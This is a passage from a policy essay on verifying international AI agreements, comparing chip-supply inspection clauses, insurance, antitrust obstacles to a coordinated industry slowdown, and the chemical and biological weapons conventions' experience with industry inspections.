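The international inspectors would not need to see a company's weights or code, so its secrets would stay in its home country. The certificate would not bind the company directly, but would affect it through its customers and suppliers, which gives it a reason to lobby for a competent regulator. A developer in Malaysia, for instance, could lose its supply of Nvidia chips because of its government's failings.

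The model comes partly from aviation. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how well states oversee their airlines. It can't ground airlines itself, but other governments use its findings, or their own assessments, to decide which countries' airlines may fly to them. In 2015, ICAO publicly flagged serious concerns about Thailand's regulator. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and recertified its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

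This is encouraging evidence that the loss of trade can make a government repair its regulator. But Thailand needed foreign airports more than those airports needed Thai airlines. The Boeing 737 MAX is a better guide to what happens in a powerful country. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a high reputation, so other regulators largely relied on its approval of the aircraft. But the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A favorable audit of the FAA's staff and procedures had not revealed that the agency depended too heavily on Boeing.

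Shipping has a longer and more mixed record. A ship follows the safety rules of the country where its owner registers it, and owners can choose a country with low fees and light supervision. Many registries leave the technical checks to private classification societies, which the shipowners pay. One society had certified the tanker *Erika* before it broke up off Brittany in 1999, and French courts later convicted the society over the oil spill. Countries have responded by letting their port officials inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones, and by inspecting ships from badly performing registries more often.

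The AI equivalent of a port inspection would be a check on chips or models when they cross a border. Chips pass through customs, but models arrive over the internet, and it would be hard to tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country had used AI to design an imported car. A ban on exporting chips would therefore be much easier to enforce than a ban on importing AI products.

Certification seems well suited to the many countries that host data centres built with foreign chips, but weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. No certifying body could easily cut the United States off from chips that American companies design, and China is building its own supply. The United States could also deny chips to China even if an independent auditor had cleared China, which would then have little reason to admit the auditor.

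### Inspection as a condition of supply

A chip seller could write inspection into its contracts. The buyer would agree to keep the chips at a declared address, install approved network taps, admit inspectors from a named body, and impose the same terms on anyone who rents the chips. A cloud company could require the same of its customers.

The clothing industry has tried something similar. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed a binding agreement with trade unions. Independent engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories and published their reports. If a factory refused to cooperate, all the brands had to stop buying from it. The unions could also take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand settled a case for $2.3 million.

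That agreement does better than the White House pledge on most of the four tests. A contract bound the companies, the inspectors were independent, and breaches had consequences. But the agreement could operate only while the host state tolerated it. Bangladesh's courts and government pressed the foreign-run inspectorate to leave, and a local body took over its work in 2020.

An AI contract would be strongest where the supplier keeps control of the equipment. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. A company that sells chips outright has less power, because the US Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that selling a product ends the seller's patent rights in it. Nvidia could still sue a buyer for breaking the sales contract, but normally not a later owner who never signed it. If it leased the chips instead, it could demand them back. Google, which designs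 its own chips and runs its own data centres, has no outside supplier with comparable control.

The supplier also needs a reason to include the clause. Nvidia is unlikely to impose it alone, because it would lose sales if buyers could get similar chips without inspectors. A government can provide the reason by making the clause a condition of an export licence. The contract then applies one state's rules inside another, and the main thing still missing is the host government's promise not to obstruct the inspectors.

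Insurers have a better commercial reason to inspect. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because each explosion cost it money. An AI insurer could similarly require safety tests, security checks and access to incident logs before covering a developer.

This works for ordinary accidents but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion:

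expected harm to society = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

expected cost to the insurer = 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

The insurer would have little reason to spend more than $1 million a year to prevent the disaster, although prevention would be worth up to a thousand times as much to everyone else. A law could require higher cover, but no insurer could pay a trillion-dollar claim. A developer with enough money could also go uninsured.

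### When competitors agree to slow down

Inspection clauses would work best if all the large suppliers adopted them together, and limits on training would be easier to bear if all the large developers accepted them. Either agreement could break competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing their harms to competition against their benefits to competition.

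Four consumers brought this problem to court on 18 September 2026. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules.

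The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and suggested that the government grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI executive then confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the waiver request proves the companies knew the risk and that the decision to go ahead proves intent.

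These statements probably don't amount to an agreement. Rivals can call for the same policy without promising one another anything, and none of the public statements described so far sets a specific limit or date. A signed cap on training would be much easier to challenge in court. OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on capability limits would raise the same problem. If 20 million subscribers had each lost $1 of value a month for a year, the triple damages the plaintiffs seek would total $720 million.

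The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, because the two together could shield them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

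The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit that stops everyone from training larger models also protects whoever is ahead when it begins. An exemption only for sharing incident reports and testing methods would carry much less of this risk, but it would not cover a slowdown.

Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an antitrust exemption but would welcome official guidance. Several suggest a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert thinks an ordinary standard-setting body could handle safety within existing law. Another warns that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition.

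A third expert doubts that safety can count in the companies' favour at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. By the same reasoning, AI companies could defend a shared test as a way to help customers compare products, but they would struggle to defend a cap by arguing that faster competition is dangerous.

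Guidance would not remove the threat of private lawsuits either, because in a business review letter the Justice Department states only its own intentions. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence needs, and gives companies that follow them a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An administration that regards the companies' request as an attempt to shut out competitors is unlikely to offer this protection for a slowdown.

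One expert prefers regulation in advance to any arrangement among the companies, because the major developers have shown they lack the incentives to protect the public. Regulation would also resolve most of the antitrust problem. If Congress set a limit on training and required inspections, each company would be obeying the law and would not need to agree on anything with its rivals. American companies can also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to government from antitrust claims.

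## Would AI companies accept inspection, as chemical companies did?

In 1997 American chemical companies asked the Senate to approve a treaty that would let foreign inspectors into their plants. Four years later the United States rejected an inspection system for biological weapons. American drug companies had opposed parts of that system. AI companies resemble both industries in some ways, and how closely depends on whether they train models, run data centres or make chips.

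### How the chemical industry came round

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War, and it later lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, attitudes changed during the Vietnam War, when protests over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image.

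The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also wanted to help write the treaty rather than risk getting a bad one, and they knew that opposing a ban would hurt their image. In 1987 the CMA's board made support for the ban its formal policy, and executives from ten large companies began meeting American officials regularly.

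The companies still worried about the cost of compliance, the inspections themselves, the loss of confidential information and shutdowns (Standfield 2021, *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Office of Technology Assessment thought companies could manage the risk of spying if they prepared well. Competitors already had many other ways to steal secrets, so inspections might add little to the threat.

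### The Canberra conference

In September 1989 the Australian government brought diplomats from more than 60 countries together with chemical companies in Canberra. Iraq had recently used gas against Iran, and investigators had linked European firms to Libya's attempts to make chemical weapons. In *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, Canberra*, Australia's prime minister, Hawke (1989), told the companies that they had "nothing to fear, and much to gain" from a chemical weapons convention. He argued that honest traders would be more likely to fall under suspicion without one.

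Companies representing about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production then pledged to help achieve a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that the major producers had disagreed about inspections, and that the pledge took months of private negotiation. Delegates from developing countries, who feared that a ban would hold back their economies, were the last to agree.

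The pledge was easy to sign because it contained no inspection rules. In practice, it led to a forum of trade associations from North America, Europe, Japan and Australia, which met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva. Industry experts helped shape the inspection procedures, and the final text gave companies advance notice, time limits, confidentiality rules and the right to cover sensitive equipment.

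Companies also stood to lose trade if their country stayed outside the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, a sheet written by the Clinton White House, gives the CMA's estimate that $500 million to $600 million a year in American chemical trade would be at risk. The argument was effective in the Senate, but the trade at risk was only about 1 per cent of the industry's exports of more than $60 billion. By then the CMA had backed a ban for almost 20 years, so trade penalties probably strengthened its support more than they created it.

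Inspections turned out to be cheap in comparison. The Commerce Department estimated the cost to a company of a typical inspection at about $54,000. The White House expected roughly 140 American companies to face routine inspections, so inspecting each of them once in the same year would have cost them about $7.6 million in total. Congress's auditors visited the first seven companies inspected and heard of costs between $6,000 and $107,000. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and none reported bad publicity.

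### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. Countries would declare sites that could serve peaceful or military purposes, such as some vaccine plants. If a member suspected a violation, an executive council could vote to send investigators. Inspectors would also visit declared sites without an accusation, either at random or to clear up questions about a declaration.

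The protocol offered drug companies much the same protection as chemical companies had. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces draft confidentiality rules that closely followed the chemical ones. Unlike those at the OPCW, inspectors' secrecy agreements would never expire. A Defense Department official told Congress in September 2000 that the visits the United States favoured would be fewer, shorter and less intrusive than chemical inspections.

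The industry's main American association, PhRMA, still opposed visits without an accusation. It had supported the chemical convention, so it was not simply hostile to arms control. It accepted declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but thought other visits would do too little good to justify the risk to secrets and reputations. PhRMA explained this position in a joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists, and the Federation considered those visits essential (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*).

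An inspector could carry away much more from a biotechnology company than from a chemical plant. At a September 2000 hearing, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), Commerce Department official Roger Majak explained that a chemical plant's secret is often a catalyst that staff can easily hide. A biotechnology company's secret may be the genetic material of a microbe, and anyone with a sample could grow more of it, so Majak ruled out sampling. Comparing what enters and leaves the plant doesn't work either, because microbes multiply. They also occur in nature, which makes a false alarm more likely, and a company that sells medicines would suffer badly from a rumour that it made weapons.

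The United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the US negotiator, Mahley, argued that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant and that the list kept changing. He said inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He believed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give reliable answers. He also said that the draft endangered business secrets and research on defences against biological weapons.

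### Did drug companies defeat the protocol?

Industry had some influence on the American decision. Mahley repeated two of PhRMA's main arguments, that visitors could infer secrets from ordinary equipment and that false allegations could hurt innocent firms. PhRMA also declined to testify at the 2000 hearing, whereas the CMA had appeared before the Senate four times to support the chemical treaty. The US government already had doubts, and businesses put little pressure on it to continue.

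But the US government doubted that inspection would work before the lobbying over the draft protocol began. According to Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, it blocked negotiations in 1991 because it thought international inspectors could not verify the ban on biological weapons. By 2000 the Clinton administration had accepted some random visits despite PhRMA's objections, which suggests that the industry had no veto.

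Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, blames other governments for much of the failure. Russia wanted definitions and permitted quantities that he believed would shelter an illegal programme. Iran, China and others demanded looser export controls. He thinks the talks would have failed even if the United States had stayed. He had reason to defend his delegation, and many governments still wanted to finish the protocol in July 2001. Even so, both he and Mahley treat government doubts as the larger cause. Industry pressure made the protocol easier to abandon, and it was connected to those doubts because microbes are both hard to inspect and easy to steal.

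### Five conditions applied to AI

The table compares the two older industries with the main groups of AI companies.

| Condition | Chemical companies | Drug companies | AI developers | Cloud operators | Chip makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at stake | Almost none from the ban | Little from the ban, much from a leak | Nearly all, if the agreement limits models | Moderate for Microsoft, nearly all for AI specialists | Most of Nvidia's |
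| Secrets within an inspector's reach | A process or catalyst | A living strain | Weights and training methods | Customers' data and network design | Few from a chip count, more from security features |
| Reputation | Support repaired a bad image | A false alarm could ruin a good one | Support helps, a failed inspection hurts | Checks could reassure customers and neighbours | Foreign buyers may fear surveillance |
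| Trade | Losses if their country stayed out | Governments argued over loosening export controls | Possible loss of foreign markets | Possible loss of chips and foreign sites | Possible loss or recovery of sales to China |
| Part in the drafting | From 1978, through one main association | Consulted, but opposed to routine visits | Active, but divided | Active, often as developers too | Mostly through lobbying on exports |

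### AI developers

Weapons agents were marginal to the chemical business. In 1997 officials expected the rules for the three schedules of listed chemicals to cover fewer than 150 of roughly 20,000 American chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention left companies free to sell as much pesticide or plastic as they liked. A cap on training, by contrast, would restrict the next version of an AI developer's main product, and OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all their money from models.

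The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted a product that companies were selling, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of revenue at DuPont, the largest producer, and DuPont also expected to sell substitutes. An AI developer under a cap might still profit from selling existing models, especially if its rivals faced the same cap. It would, however, have to give up hope of pulling ahead of them.

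Daley notes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from a lead in AI has little reason to accept even a system of mutual warning. The same reasoning applies to a company that expects its lead to last. Inspections that only check tests and records should be easier to accept, because the company can keep selling its product.

Developers' statements conflict. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he told the UN that laboratories could not make the most important decisions alone, and two months later he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on capability. Brockman has also been a major funder of Leading the Future, a political fund set up in 2025 to oppose strict state AI laws.

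Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards, but withdrew its promise to pause training the same month. Google signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in July 2025 while warning against requirements that expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign that code but joined the White House pledge a year later.

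Who controls the check helps explain these positions. Developers have mostly welcomed published reports, auditors they help to choose and tests on their own computers, but they have been much less keen on a regulator that can delay a release. Neither the White House pledge nor the Paris Declaration gives a foreign inspector the right to enter a building. Without a law, developers would probably accept confidential tests of finished models but refuse to let a rival country's staff read their training code. Like drug companies' microbes, developers' model weights can be copied, so inspection could expose their secrets.

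### Cloud operators

Cloud companies would find inspection easier. They already let outside auditors certify their security, and an inspector could count chips and read meters without seeing customers' code. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, brought in more than $75 billion of the company's $282 billion revenue in the year to June 2025, and much of Azure's revenue was unrelated to training large models. Specialists such as CoreWeave depend almost entirely on AI customers and would lose far more from a cap.

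The direct cost should be bearable. Suppose an operator pays $300 million for 10,000 H100 chips and writes them off over five years. If an inspection stopped all of them for 96 hours, the limit for a visit to a Schedule 2 chemical plant, the lost time would be worth:

$300 million ÷ (5 × 365 days) × 4 days ≈ $660,000

That is about 12 times the Commerce Department's estimate for a chemical inspection, but only 0.2 per cent of the price of the chips. Most checks would not require a shutdown. A customer whose training run lost four days might mind more than the operator would.

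Operators could also gain from inspections. In February 2025 Microsoft asked the Trump administration to drop the national caps in a Biden-era rule on chip exports but keep the rule's security standards for data centres. A company with that preference might accept inspections in return for permission to build in more countries. Local opposition to data centres gives operators another reason to seek outside approval, though inspections of computing work would not address complaints about water or electricity bills.

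Cloud operators, however, have a stake in AI development. Google trains its own models, while Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. An operator may therefore welcome a count of its chips but resist a limit on what its partner does with them.

### Chip makers

Nvidia's data-centre business produced 88 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2025. A cap on training could make the largest chip orders smaller, although companies would still need chips to answer customers' questions. Inspectors who only compared serial numbers would learn little about how the chips work. Nvidia would have to reveal more if the chips had security features that reported on their use, because inspectors would need to examine the design before they trusted the reports.

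Concern for their reputation gives AI chip makers a reason to resist inspection. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in a chip it had designed for China. American senators had recently proposed that exported chips should be able to confirm their location. Nvidia replied to both governments in August that its chips should not contain backdoors or switches for disabling them remotely. But by December it had built software, optional for customers, that could show which country a chip was in. An international agreement that openly required the same feature in every maker's chips would reduce the suspicion that it served American intelligence.

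Trade could be the strongest incentive for companies to accept inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that the United States would eventually loosen export controls towards other members of the chemical convention, and called this a strong reason for companies to support it. Nvidia might accept tracking of its chips if it led to more licences to sell to China. That offer is less attractive if Chinese buyers prefer domestic chips, as their few orders for the H200 suggest.

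Developers and chip makers also disagree about who should face controls. When Anthropic called for stricter chip export rules and more enforcement in April 2025, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. The chemical industry was also divided before the Canberra conference, but one association represented most American chemical capacity. The nearest AI counterpart, the Frontier Model Forum, began in 2023 with four American developers and had no Chinese member or chip maker two years later. Governments would have to bring Chinese companies and chip makers into the talks separately.

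### Do companies that help write the rules weaken them?

Critics of the chemical convention thought large companies supported it because they could cope with its demands. At a Senate hearing on 15 April 1997, the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, quoted Donald Rumsfeld's argument that big firms' skill in dealing with governments acts as a barrier to smaller competitors. Helms added that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. The association's president, Fred Webber, replied that a third of its members had sales below $100 million. According to the White House, more than 90 per cent of the companies covered would only have to fill in a short form each year.

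The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested a worse motive, the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber angrily rejected the charge. His industry had a commercial interest in easier trade, but it had also supported American controls on such exports.

The companies' requests in the negotiations are better evidence than their motives. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts urged governments to extend random inspections to every plant able to make weapons agents or their ingredients. This was partly self-interest, since it would have spread the burden beyond Western companies, but it would also have made cheating harder. The American government at first agreed, then worried about exposing sensitive military sites and narrowed the proposal. Some developing countries also wanted it narrower.

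Other evidence supports the critics. In their joint paper, PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists proposed that a company should approve its declaration before the government submitted it, and that site managers should decide what visitors saw. A dishonest company could have delayed its declaration by withholding approval. The chemical industry has also tried to limit the inspectorate since the convention came into force. Its world association, ICCA, argues that the OPCW has a limited remit to provide training and other help to its members, and complains that some of the OPCW's work on chemical safety can imply that the industry is fundamentally unsafe.

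Diplomats negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention needed industry's help because they did not know how a chemical plant worked. Will Carpenter of the Chemical Manufacturers Association said that industry brought them "to reality" about what the treaty needed to be technically sound, and companies tried out the declaration forms and inspections before governments adopted them. An AI agreement would need similar help. Only people who run large clusters know how often chips fail, which logs survive and how much idle time is normal, and an inspector needs all three to judge whether a company has hidden a training run.

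The same knowledge lets a company shape a rule in its own favor without anyone noticing. For example, the perplexity limits that OpenAI has proposed would apply to Anthropic's models sooner than to equally good ones from OpenAI if governments measured perplexity per token. This bias may be unintentional, but a diplomat could easily miss it. Companies should therefore help design and test the inspections, with rivals and independent engineers checking their advice. Governments should decide what the agreement limits and publish the changes each company requested.
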